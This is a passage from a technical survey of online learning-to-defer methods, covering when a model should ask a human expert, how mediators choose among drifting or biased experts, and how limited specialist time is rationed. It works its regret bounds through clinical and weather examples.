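Raman and colleagues showed that when some candidate rule is always correct, the best learner's number of mistakes must either stay constant, grow like √T, or grow like T. The rate can depend on which answer is rare. If exactly one kind of patient out of infinitely many needs the expert, a learner that sees every label makes one mistake, but a learner with selective feedback makes on the order of √T, because it has to keep checking patients who probably don't need the expert. If every kind except one needs the expert, the learner can ask by default and finds the exception after a single needless request.

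They also dropped the assumption that some candidate rule is always correct. Regret against the best candidate rule over T cases then lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees every label and some candidate rule is always correct. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate as T increases, but they leave a wide range for the regret itself, from about 35 to 910 when L = 1 and T = 10,000.

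Random checks may be hard to justify to patients, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that they aren't strictly necessary. If one of the candidate rules is always correct, a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes to the order of √(LT log T). *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of the cases, as a clinic working through a backlog could, and finds four possible growth rates for the number of mistakes instead of three.

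### Counting mistakes and requests separately

Apple tasting adds needless requests and missed errors together. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) counts them separately, because extra requests may be much less harmful than extra mistakes when a device sends hard cases to a larger model. The learner sees the correct answer only when it abstains. It is compared with the rule that abstains least among the candidates that make no mistakes on the whole sequence. Such a rule always exists because one candidate abstains every time.

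The algorithm discards every candidate rule that has made an observed mistake. If the remaining rules agree on a case, it does what they propose. If they disagree, it abstains with probability p to get the correct answer, and otherwise gives any answer that one of the remaining rules proposes. A bad rule can therefore make about 1/p mistakes before the algorithm discards it, and N bad rules can make about N/p.

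The exact bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an adaptive adversary, who picks each case after seeing what the learner has done so far:

- mistakes ≤ 9N ln(2N/δ) / p
- excess abstentions ≤ pT + √(2p(1 − p)T ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)

Setting p = √(N/T) makes both mistakes and excess abstentions grow like √(NT), apart from logarithms. More generally, a learner can keep mistakes to about T^μ if it accepts about T^(1−μ) excess abstentions. For 10,000 cases, leaving out constants, that could mean 100 mistakes and 100 excess abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 excess abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off scales with T, even when the cases are independent draws.

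However, the bound's constants are large. With 10 candidate rules, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, it allows 371 excess abstentions and about 17,000 mistakes, more than the number of cases. At a million cases, it allows about 170,000 mistakes. The bound shows how mistakes scale, but it is too loose for a clinic to use in planning.

A rate of √T is still better than what is possible when a request only provides information. In label-efficient prediction, the learner has to predict even when it requests a label. If requests and excess mistakes grow at the same rate, the best possible rate is T^(2/3), or 464 for 10,000 cases before constants. Abstaining helps more than requesting a label because it also prevents a mistake on the current case.

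An error-free policy is a poor benchmark when cases are noisy. In the worked example, the model makes some errors even on easy cases, so over a long stream the only error-free policy is to ask every time. A mediator that always asked would have no excess abstentions by this measure, even though asking only on hard cases results in a lower loss.

### The basic rate for one type of case

Assigning a loss to both requests and errors gives a more useful comparison. Suppose all cases are of one type and independent, the model errs on each with unknown probability q, and the expert is always right. Each error adds a loss of 1, and each request adds a loss of k. The best policy is to trust the model if q < k and ask the expert if q > k. Choosing wrongly adds an expected loss of Δ = |q − k| per case.

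The mediator starts by asking. After n answers, it knows the share q̂ on which the model was wrong. It stops asking only if

q̂ + √(ln T / n) < k.

The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of the model's error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average is far from its true value. Here it implies that the chance of the estimate being too low after any given n answers is at most 1/T². Since n takes at most T values, the chance that the estimate is ever too low is at most 1/T.

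If q > k, asking is the right choice and adds no regret. Regret comes only from stopping by mistake, which happens with probability at most 1/T and adds at most ΔT, so the expected regret is at most Δ.

If q < k, every request is needless and adds Δ. The observed share q̂ settles near q, so the mediator stops once the safety margin √(ln T / n) falls below about Δ, which takes about ln T / Δ² requests. Multiplying by the cost of each gives the basic rate:

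regret ≈ (ln T / Δ²) · Δ = ln T / Δ.

A rigorous version also allows for q̂ being too high, which multiplies the result by at most 4. Zhu and Nowak give a matching count of on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² labels to settle one type of case with failure probability δ. Here δ has to be about 1/T because a wrong decision to stop can last for all the remaining cases, which gives the ln T.

In the worked example, the request cost is 0.3 and the model errs on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, so the gap between the request cost and the error rate is 0.2 for both. With T = 10,000, ln T is 9.2. The mediator needs about 9.2/0.04 = 230 requests to learn not to ask on easy cases, which adds 46 to its regret. On hard cases, asking is the right choice, and the chance that the mediator ever stops is below 1 in 10,000. Always asking would have a regret of 1,000.

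A smaller gap takes longer to detect but matters less. If the model erred on 28% of cases, the gap would be 0.02, and detecting it would take 23,000 requests, more than the 10,000 cases available. But asking every time would add only 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 to the regret. Regret is largest when the gap is about √(ln T / T), here 0.03, where the mediator needs all its cases to detect the gap. Regret is then about √(T ln T), or 303.

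### Why the safety margin is necessary

Suppose the mediator left out the margin and stopped asking whenever the observed error rate fell below 0.3. Half the time, the model is right on the first hard case, so the observed error rate is zero and the mediator stops asking for good.

Waiting longer lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, as in the earlier trial of 100 requests. After ten hard cases, the chance of stopping by mistake is still 5.5%, which adds about 55 to the average regret over 10,000 cases and about ten times as much over 100,000. Checking again after the eleventh and twelfth answers only gives the mediator more chances to stop by mistake.

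The margin makes the mediator lean towards overestimating the model's error rate, which is safer than underestimating it. If the estimate is too high, the mediator keeps asking and so corrects it, but an estimate that is too low does not get corrected this way.

Because of the margin, the mediator cannot stop before its 103rd request when T = 10,000, even if the model has been right every time. The calculation also covers only one type of case. With a hundred unrelated types, the mediator would have to repeat this process for each one, so the methods that follow let an answer about one case count for similar cases.

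### Learning from similar cases

Réveillard and colleagues use geometry to decide when to ask the expert. They represent each case as a point in d dimensions, such as the list of numbers a language model produces for a question, and assume that the points sharing each of the N possible correct answers form a convex region. If the expert has given two points the same answer, every point between them must have that answer too. For each answer, their conservative classifier takes the convex hull of the earlier cases with that answer, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. If a new case lies inside one of these hulls, the classifier gives that hull's answer. Otherwise it asks the expert. As long as the expert and the assumption are right, the classifier never makes a mistake.

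Suppose a diagnosis depends only on the level of one blood marker, so the problem is one-dimensional. If n earlier patients had readings in a region, the next patient from that region falls outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1). The sum of these probabilities grows logarithmically, so the classifier makes at most 2N ln(T + 1) requests over T patients, where N is the number of diagnoses. With two diagnoses and 10,000 patients, it makes at most 37 requests, for a regret of at most 11 at a request cost of 0.3. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth in one dimension.

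These figures are low partly because the expert's answers contain no noise. One answer settles a range of the scale, whereas the mediator in the basic calculation needed hundreds of answers to estimate an error rate. The comparison policy is also the strictest possible, since it knows every correct answer and never asks.

In d dimensions, the regret bound grows like (ln T)^d, where T is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, (ln T)² is 85 and (ln T)⁵ is 66,000, so at five dimensions the bound, ignoring constants, exceeds the number of cases. The leading constant shrinks as d rises, but Réveillard and colleagues expect the bound to be informative only once T is exponential in d. The text representations in their experiments have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions, so even the smallest would require on the order of e^784 questions, more than any system will ever receive.

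They analyse a simpler method for horizons up to e^d. It asks until it can locate the centre of each answer's cluster, then picks the nearest centre. If the clusters are equally common and far enough apart, its regret is proportional to N log N and doesn't grow with T. But N can be large. A test on groups of similar Quora questions had 1,103 possible answers, and the method's regret still grew almost linearly.

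A third method did best in that test. It guesses when a question is much closer to one hull than to any other, and a threshold sets how much closer it must be. However, the method has no proven regret bound, and the reported results use the threshold that worked best on the data, which someone running a live system could not know in advance.

All the bounds by Réveillard and colleagues require independent cases. An adversary choosing the cases could always place the next one halfway between the closest pair with different answers. The learner would then have to ask nearly every time or risk an error with constant probability, so regret would be linear. The method of Gangrade and colleagues can withstand an adversary because it assumes a finite list of candidate rules, which this repeated halving eventually exhausts.

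Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, studies a setting where an adversary can insert cases among independent draws and the learner isn't told which are which. Abstentions on inserted cases don't count against the learner. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, Montasser's algorithm keeps both its excess errors and its abstentions on the independent draws to about T^(2/3), even if the correct answers follow no candidate rule. If they do follow one, both can be about √T, and earlier work shows that some problems don't allow better. The learner sees the correct answer after every case or, in a variant, only when it predicts, so these guarantees don't carry over directly to a mediator that learns by asking.

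### Keeping the error rate below a limit

A hospital may want to set an acceptable error rate instead of a price for each error. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that can either pay for a test, which reveals whether a patient is ill, or predict illness from the patient's features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients misclassified so far must stay below a limit α after every patient. If α is 5%, a single error among the first 19 patients would break the limit, so the hospital has to test heavily at the start.

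The analysis assumes independent patients and a logistic model, in which a weighted sum of the features determines the probability of illness. The comparison policy knows the weights and the mix of patients, and tests everyone whose probability is close enough to 50%. The algorithm has to estimate both, so it uses a wider testing band than its estimates suggest. Over T patients, it performs on the order of √T more tests than the comparison policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. The experiments use only simulated patients.

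The limit applies to all patients together, including those the hospital tests, who cannot be misclassified. If the hospital tests half of them, an overall limit of 5% allows an error rate of 10% among the untested. The limit also counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, although in an epidemic a missed illness means sending an infectious patient home.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

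Sublinear regret is little comfort if one mistake can end everything. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per case sounds small, but the chance of getting through 10,000 such cases is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of survival instead of adding up losses. If μₜ(a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe on case t, then

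regret = Π μₜ(expert's action) − Π μₜ(mediator's action)

where each product runs over all T cases. The aim is for this total to approach zero as T grows, while the share of cases on which the mediator asks also approaches zero. The mediator never observes the survival chances and learns only from the expert's actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the expert does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk limited by the distance between the two.

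Even so, their first theorem shows that if the number of requests grows more slowly than T, regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so the mediator almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided. The proof divides the possible cases into so many sections that the mediator cannot ask in most of them. There, it must guess which of two actions is safe. Each wrong guess carries a tiny risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain.

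The positive result assumes that the expert's behaviour follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm assigns weights to the candidate rules and updates them by querying the expert at random times, which limits how often it acts differently from the expert. It also queries the expert whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the expert took the proposed action, which limits the harm from any one mistake.

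If n is the number of dimensions that describe a case and T is the number of cases, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. With one dimension and 10,000 cases, these expressions equal 0.05 and about 2,150. With ten dimensions, they equal 0.65 and about 8,000, so the mediator would make requests in 80% of cases and still have little protection. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is very slow for cases as complicated as patients.

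This regret includes no penalty for requests, which makes its rate look better than the rates for regret that does penalize them. Low regret also does not mean safety if the expert is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no expert who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### What regret means for one patient

A regret bound limits how much worse an algorithm does in total than a comparison policy, usually averaged over the algorithm's random choices. It doesn't guarantee that the decision on any particular case is right, and the comparison policy may make errors itself. In the worked example, about 4,770 easy cases remain once the mediator trusts the model on them, and the model gets about 477 wrong. None of those errors adds to the expected regret, because the best policy would also trust the model on those cases.

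Total regret can also be low even when the system is always wrong about a small group. If a rare type of patient makes up 10 of the 10,000 cases and the mediator accepts a wrong diagnosis every time, asking would have reduced the loss by 0.7 per patient. The group adds only 7 to the regret, regardless of how much harm the wrong diagnoses cause those ten people.

The rates below leave out constants and, in most rows, logarithms. They are not a ranking, since the comparison policies differ.

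| Setting | When the learner sees the answer | Comparison policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention cheaper than a coin toss, adversary | After every case | Best of N candidate rules, never abstains | log N / (1 − 2c), constant in T |
| Abstention hides the answer, adversary | Only after predicting | Best of K candidate rules, may abstain | √(T log K) |
| Apple tasting with an always-correct candidate rule, adversary | Only after tasting | The correct rule | Constant, √T or T |
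| Apple tasting with arbitrary answers, adversary | Only after tasting | Best candidate rule | √(LT) |
| Online selective classification, adaptive adversary | Only after abstaining | Error-free candidate rule that abstains least | √(NT) mistakes and √(NT) excess abstentions |
| One type of case, independent draws | Only after asking | Better of always asking and always trusting | log T / Δ, at worst √(T log T) |
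| Convex regions, independent draws | Only after asking | Knows every answer, never asks | (log T)^d |
| Separated, equally common clusters, T up to e^d | Only after asking | Knows every answer, never asks | N log N |
| Ordinary and adversarial cases mixed, arbitrary answers | After every case | Best candidate rule for errors, no abstention on ordinary cases | T^(2/3) for both |
| Error rate below a fixed limit, independent draws | Only after testing | Testing threshold set with full knowledge | √T excess tests |
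| Irreversible mistakes, learnable expert | Only after asking | The expert | Regret T^(−1/(2n+1)) with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests |

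## What if there are several experts whose availability and reliability change?

The guarantees so far mostly assume one expert who is always available and always right. A hospital has several senior doctors, who work shifts, know different diseases and get tired. A mediator there has to decide whether to consult a doctor and which one, and its estimate of a doctor's accuracy can go out of date.

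Dang and colleagues designed an online mediator for this situation. Each case arrives with a list of the experts on duty. An adversary picks the whole sequence of cases and lists in advance, but the probability that a given label is correct for a given case stays fixed. The mediator either predicts a label or defers to one expert on the list, whose answer is then final. It receives feedback only on the action it chose (bandit feedback).

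The comparison policy is the best fixed scoring rule in hindsight, which may also use any expert on duty. A policy that could change its rule after seeing each answer would be too strict a comparison, because if the labels were coin tosses and the experts were all wrong, it would never err, while any mediator would err half the time.

A wrong label from the mediator incurs a loss of 1. An expert's loss is their error plus a fee, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. With a fee of 0.1, it is (error + 0.1)/1.1. The scaling slightly favours experts. An expert who is wrong half the time has an expected loss of 0.60 before scaling and 0.545 after. A mediator that is wrong 57% of the time would therefore defer to this expert under the scaled loss but not the original one.

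### How the algorithm learns

The mediator keeps a set of weights for each label and each expert. In every round it does four things:

1. **Score.** It computes a weighted sum of the case's features for each label and each expert on duty. It then subtracts the average, so that the scores add up to zero. This doesn't change which is highest.
2. **Act.** It usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks one of the available actions at random.
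3. **Estimate.** It divides the feedback by the probability of the action it took. If an expert had a 2% chance of selection, the result counts 50 times, to make up for the rounds in which the mediator would have learned nothing about that expert. The estimate is right on average but noisy.
4. **Update.** It moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the estimated loss, and shrinks them if they exceed a size limit B.

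As in Mozannar and Sontag's batch method, the last step needs a smoother loss than the true one. Dang and colleagues use a convex stand-in, known as a surrogate loss:

Φ = ℓ(y) + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ) · ℓ(j), where ℓ(a) = Σ max(0, 1 + score(b)) over all available actions b other than a.

Here y is the correct label, j ranges over the available experts, and cⱼ is expert j's loss. Each ℓ(a) pushes the scores of all the other actions down to −1, which pushes the score of a up because the scores add up to zero. The correct label's score gets a full push, and each expert's score gets a stronger push the lower that expert's loss is.

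Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the only expert has an expected loss of 0.3. Deferring is better than predicting the most likely label, which has an expected loss of 0.5. The expected surrogate loss is lowest, at 4.0, when the expert scores 3 and every label scores −1. Swapping the scores of the expert and the most likely label raises it to 4.8. Predicting instead of deferring therefore adds 0.2 to the expected true loss and 0.8 to the expected surrogate loss.

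For this stand-in, the extra true loss is never larger than the extra stand-in loss. That lets Dang and colleagues convert one kind of regret into the other:

true regret ≤ stand-in regret + Σ γₜ,

where the sum is the price of the random choices over all rounds. The conversion is worse for other common losses. With the logistic loss, it involves a square root, so a stand-in regret of 100 over 10,000 cases guarantees only that the true regret from the chosen scores is below a limit of at least 1,414.

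### Two versions of the bound

Without further conditions on the scores, the algorithm's regret grows like T^(2/3). After the first few rounds, it explores with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, which adds up to about 700 random choices over 10,000 cases. Exploring less would reduce the number of random choices but make the estimates noisier.

Dang and colleagues have published two versions of the result, with different constants. In the abstract from the May 2026 proceedings, Dang and colleagues give a rate of (n + nₑ)T^(2/3), where n is the number of labels and nₑ the number of experts. Under a "low-noise condition", it improves to (n + nₑ)√T. The later version, a revision from August 2026, gives

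(B·N^(3/2)·ρ + 1)·T^(2/3), or B·N^(3/2)·ρ·√T + B²·N³·ρ² under a "concentrated-score condition".

Here N = n + nₑ, and ρ is an upper bound on the size of a case's features. With three labels, three experts, B = 6, ρ = √2 and 10,000 cases, the general rate is about 2,800 in the first version and 58,000 in the second, ignoring constant factors. The second rate exceeds the number of cases until there are about two million cases.

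The revised abstract also adds the assumption that a single set of weights achieves the stand-in's lowest possible value on every case. In the example, that means a score of exactly 3 for the best action and −1 for the rest. Linear scores can rarely do this. Suppose the only feature is a blood marker, and the best action is to consult the expert at readings of 1 and 2 but to trust the model at 3. The expert's scores at those three readings would have to be 3, 3 and −1, and no straight line passes through those points. The assumption can hold if each type of case has its own indicator feature, but then the mediator learns little about one type from another. When the assumption fails, the bound gains a term that can grow in proportion to T.

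The condition for the √T rate is even more restrictive. Each label has a score equal to its probability, and each expert has a score of 1 minus their expected loss. The best action must hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score. The labels' scores add up to 1, so an expert can never hold more than half. With 10,000 cases, the required share is 99%, so the best action must be a label, and the available experts must have a combined score of about 0.01 or less. The faster rate therefore applies only when the model is almost certain and every expert is almost always wrong, which makes a mediator unnecessary. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as theoretical and do not claim that their test data satisfy it.

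The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the others, and their availability and areas of knowledge drifted over time. The system's accuracy rose during the drift, and it mostly consulted experts who were right. The step size in the test differed from the one in the theorem.

Another test used real people's labels for small images, with noise added to lower each expert's accuracy to about 44%. The method got 65.2% of images right and deferred on 95% of them. A simple rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the model's confidence was below 50% got 61.5% right and deferred on 55%. The reported losses match the error rate plus a penalty of 0.05 per deferral. With a penalty above about 0.095, the simple rule's decisions would have had the lower loss, although the method might have learned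 to defer less under that penalty.

### Correcting an expert who is always too high

The approaches above all use the expert's answer unchanged. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that an inaccurate expert can still be worth consulting if the mediator can correct the answer.

Suppose a system's own temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 4. An outside forecaster follows every change in the weather but runs 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors of variance 0.25. The forecaster's mean squared error is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Adding a fee of 1 brings the total to 10.25, so the system should use its own forecast rather than the forecaster's raw one. Subtracting 3 degrees from the outside forecast reduces its error to 0.25 and the total to 1.25, so the forecaster is then worth the fee.

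In the protocol, the system sees its own forecast h, the experts on duty and their fees. It then either uses h or picks an expert and commits to a correction function Δ. If it asks, it pays the fee, receives the expert's answer M, and predicts

M + Δ(M − h).

The function can shift the answer, rescale its disagreement with h, and add quadratic and cubic adjustments. For the forecaster above, the right function subtracts 3. The system receives the true outcome after every round, but it receives an expert's answer only when it pays for one.

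A good expert looks bad until the system has learned to correct the expert's errors. Suppose the system subtracts the forecaster's average error so far from each new forecast. The first consultation has an expected cost of 10.25, because there is nothing to subtract yet. The next three have expected costs of 1.50, 1.38 and 1.33. The average cost per consultation falls below 4 only after the fourth, so a system that judged the forecaster by this average would stop after the first and never learn the correction.

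Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, instead estimates the loss each expert would have after the best correction. They prove that the total extra loss from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of consultations, which limits how misleading the early losses can be. The algorithm widens its confidence bounds to allow for this, and gives less weight to losses it recorded when its estimate was very uncertain. It consults an expert if

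estimated loss of h − estimated corrected loss − fee + bonus > 0,

where the bonus is larger for experts about whom it knows less. Each expert has a personal correction, which the algorithm mixes with one fitted to all experts. A new expert can therefore benefit from what the others have in common, and a returning one keeps the correction learned earlier.

For a fixed set of experts and features, regret is, with high probability, at most on the order of √T·log T. Regret is measured against a policy that is given the probabilities of all outcomes and answers, and picks the best expert and correction before seeing the current answer. The proof assumes that both the best correction's coefficients and the remaining loss are linear in known features. If a forecaster is accurate on mild days but poor on very hot and very cold ones, the loss is U-shaped in temperature, so the features would need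 to include something like the temperature squared.

The experiments compared the algorithm with seven others that use experts' answers unchanged. Costs include fees:

| Stream | Response-Aware UCB | Best of the seven | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures, simulated sensors | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi climate | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

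Most of the gain seems to come from correcting the answers. A simpler confidence-bound algorithm with the same corrections matched Response-Aware UCB on three of the four streams and did worse on the fourth, Delhi. The bonus size and weighting used in the tests came from trials on earlier data instead of from the theorem.

On Jena and Delhi the algorithm consulted an expert in every scored round, so those results provide little evidence of how well it decides when to ask. A further test on Jena raised the fee in six steps. Consultations fell from 96% of rounds to 0.1%, and the algorithm had the lowest cost at every fee.

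### When an expert tires or improves

An average of all of an expert's past results is slow to reflect changes in accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats accuracy as a function of workload, and draws on mammography data in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If a doctor's overall accuracy fell by the same amount in a straight line, and the mediator saw whether each answer was right, the average after 100 answers would be about 72%, 6 points above the doctor's current accuracy.

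Discounting gives older answers less weight. If each new answer reduces the weight of earlier ones by 10%, the estimate is about 1 point too high. But it is based on the equivalent of about 19 answers, so its standard error is 11 points, almost as large as the whole decline. With a 2% discount, the estimate is about 4 points too high and its standard error is 5 points, which is little better than the plain average.

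Restart methods keep all the data until a statistical test detects a change, then start again. They suit sudden changes, such as a new doctor taking over a shift. To detect a drop from 78% to 66% at two standard errors, the test needs about 110 answers from before the drop and 110 from after it, so the doctor's shift may well end before the test detects the drop.

A mediator can detect that a doctor is tiring from their errors, but it can't detect their recovery once it has stopped consulting the doctor. Mou and colleagues raise this problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to check. In a confidence-bound algorithm, discounting can prompt these checks automatically, because uncertainty about the doctor grows as old answers lose weight, and eventually the algorithm consults the doctor again. A restart method can't detect a change in answers it never receives, so it has to schedule some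 checks.

Dang and colleagues allow for drift by including time as a feature of each case. With linear scores, however, the ranking of two actions can switch only once over time for otherwise identical cases. That is enough for a doctor who steadily tires, but modelling one who recovers after lunch and tires again would require further features, such as the time since the last break.

In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) model the changes instead of forgetting old data. They first use an archive of outcomes and every available expert's forecasts to estimate how the forecasts move together, how each expert varies independently, and how both patterns change when conditions switch, for example when demand for electricity suddenly shifts.

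When experts' forecasts are correlated, consulting one expert also provides information about the others. Under certain conditions, it reduces the variance in the system's prediction of another expert's forecast by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two experts' forecasts. For example, a correlation of 0.8 gives a 64% reduction. The system also keeps updating its estimate of an absent expert, so it doesn't have to start again when they return.

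This system always takes the action with the lowest expected cost and never explores on purpose. Its regret can still be on the order of √T if one of its models is accurate and the outcomes or the archive show which expert is better. The archive requirement is easy to meet for forecasting models because they can all process the same day's data, but few hospitals have records in which every doctor diagnosed every patient.

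On three weather datasets, the system had a lower cost than eight bandit algorithms, by 1.2% on Delhi, 9.6% on Jena and 1.7% on Melbourne. Forgetting did not help much in the same tests. Both restart methods did worse than LinUCB, the standard confidence-bound algorithm, on all three datasets. Discounting did worse than LinUCB on two and slightly better on Melbourne. In the four streams of *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the restart methods also did worse than the versions that kept all their data, and discounting beat those versions only on Delhi. The experts on the real weather data were fixed models and only the weather changed, so these results don't show how forgetting would work with a human expert who gets tired.

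Mou and colleagues built a system that learns an expert's usual pattern over a session from training data, then uses a recurrent neural network to adjust that pattern based on the expert's recent results. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three image annotators in their original order. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers.

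Almost all of the benefit came from the learned pattern. In simulations based on the same annotators, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped slightly more when accuracy fell unexpectedly, adding at most 0.58 points during a 15-point drop. Mou and colleagues estimated each annotator's pattern from the same 200 answers they used in the replay, so the replay doesn't show that the pattern would recur in the next session. If it didn't, the system would have to rely on feedback, which added little in these simulations.

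### Asking for feedback separately

So far, the mediator has learned about an expert only by using them. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to use an expert from the decision to learn about one. Its experts are K language models, and the system sends each prompt to one of them. Users rarely grade the answers, so the system can pay for a grade from a person or a stronger model, but only m times over T prompts.

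The system picks the language model with the highest upper confidence bound on quality. Once a model has answered T/m prompts, it requests a grade for one of that model's earlier answers. It chooses the answer whose grade would most reduce the system's uncertainty, which need not be the latest one. If the system could only request a grade for the latest answer, it might, by bad luck, keep getting grades for prompts unlike all the others.

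Wei and colleagues assume that an answer's expected quality is linear in d features of the prompt. Apart from logarithms, regret is then at most on the order of

d·T·√(K/m).

The regret bound grows like √T, where T is the number of prompts, if the system grades a fixed share of answers. If the number of grades stays fixed as prompts keep arriving, the bound grows in proportion to T. The bound is loose. With 60,000 prompts, six models, 40 features and 10,000 grades, it is about 58,800, while the measured regret on a dataset of graded answers was 1,839.

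Grading only the latest answer gave a regret of 2,538 in that test, so choosing among past answers reduced it by 28%. With 1,000 grades, the reduction was only 5%. Regret fell much further, to 673, when the system received grades for all six models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a total of 6,000 grades. This requires generating six answers to each of those prompts, which is practical for language models but would mean having six doctors examine the same patient.

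A clinic could separate the decisions in a similar way by acting on the model's diagnosis and having a senior doctor review selected records later. The mediator would learn from these reviews, but they would come too late to prevent errors for those patients. Reviews of old records would also measure how reliable a doctor was at the time, and that may have changed since.

### From models to people

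The proof for Response-Aware UCB assumes that consulting an expert never changes the outcome. That is true of weather forecasts, but medical advice often changes what happens to patients. Suppose a doctor correctly warns that 100 patients will develop a disease without treatment, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of them. The records then contain 40 apparent false alarms. An algorithm that learns to correct experts' answers would learn that the doctor overestimates risk, and would lower the doctor's future estimates. If clinicians then treated fewer patients, more people would fall ill.

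People may also respond to being corrected. A forecaster who learns that the system always subtracts 3 degrees might start adding 3 more, or might fix the bias. Either change would make the correction wrong until the system relearned it. The experiments used fixed models, which could not react in these ways.

Those models also don't become less reliable from being consulted. Dang and colleagues' theorem allows reliability to change in almost any way, as long as the changes are fixed before the mediator makes its random choices. It therefore doesn't apply if a doctor tires because the mediator keeps sending them cases.

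The experiments with human labels leave out this effect too. In the image test by Dang and colleagues, the program drew each "expert's" labels at random from a pool of many annotators' labels, so no individual could tire or improve. Mou and colleagues kept each annotator's answers in order, but no mediator had chosen the images they labelled. A real mediator would mostly hand over images that were difficult for it, and a day of difficult images might tire an annotator sooner.

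## How should a mediator ration limited human time?

In the clinic example, the request cost was the same for every patient. In practice, a hospital may have a set number of specialist hours for the year, or a few reviewers who take cases in turn while the rest wait. Each consultation then uses time that another case may need more, so the mediator has to estimate how valuable that time is to other cases while it learns whose judgement to trust.

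### How a budget becomes a price

In the earlier worked example, asking the expert prevents an average of 0.1 errors on an easy case and 0.5 on a hard one. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, half of them hard, and the budget covers 2,500 consultations. The mediator should use them all on hard cases, which still leaves half the hard cases without one. One more consultation would prevent an average of 0.5 errors, so the mediator should require at least that expected benefit before asking the expert. If the budget covers 7,500 consultations, the mediator can ask about every hard case and half the easy ones, and the required benefit drops to 0.1 errors.

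This calculation requires knowing the model's error rates in advance. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the mediator learn how much to value human time as it handles cases. It treats deferral as a contextual bandit with knapsacks, a contextual bandit problem in which some actions use up a limited resource. For each case, the mediator either takes the model's decision, which uses none of a known budget B, or defers to a human, which uses between 0 and 1 units of it. The human can be wrong. The expected rewards from the human and the model, and the expected human time, are linear or logistic functions of the case's features, with unknown weights.

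Reid and colleagues consider two settings, bandit feedback and what they call "full information". Under full information, the mediator also learns how the model would have done on cases the human decided, but never how the human would have done on cases the model decided. In both settings, the mediator gets more information than it would from the clinic's selective feedback, because it always learns how well an accepted prediction turned out.

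After a short period of random choices, the mediator defers if

reward from the human − λ · (human time needed) > reward from the model,

where λ = γ·T/B is the price of a unit of human time. The estimates of both rewards are deliberately high and the estimate of the time is deliberately low. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. It rises after a case that uses more than B/T, the average allowance, and falls after one that uses less.

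With 10,000 cases and a budget of 2,500 units of human time, the allowance is 0.25 units per case. Suppose γ has settled near 0.1, which makes the penalty rate 0.4 per unit, and the expected reward is 0.9 if the human decides and 0.6 if the model does. If the human needs half a unit, the gain of 0.3 from deferring exceeds the penalty of 0.2, so the mediator defers and the penalty rate rises slightly. If the human needs a full unit, the penalty of 0.4 exceeds the gain, so the model decides and the rate falls slightly.

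The comparison policy knows all the weights and the mix of cases, but must use one fixed rule throughout, and only has to stay within the budget on average. With high probability, regret is at most on the order of

(OPT/B + 1) · d · √T,

ignoring logarithms and some constants. Here OPT is the comparison policy's total reward and d is the number of features. A smaller budget therefore weakens the guarantee. The theorem also requires B to exceed about √d · T^(3/4). With 20 features and 50,000 cases, this is about 15,000 units before constants, enough to consult a human on 30% of cases even if every consultation takes the maximum time.

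That condition may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation of this size, regret was sublinear with a budget of only 8,000. Reid and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a rule that was given the model's expected reward on every case and deferred whenever that reward was below the best threshold. When the human was good exactly where the model was bad, the algorithm had no significant advantage, because a low expected reward already identified the cases to defer. When the human's and model's strengths were unrelated, the algorithm did better by learning where the human was accurate and quick.

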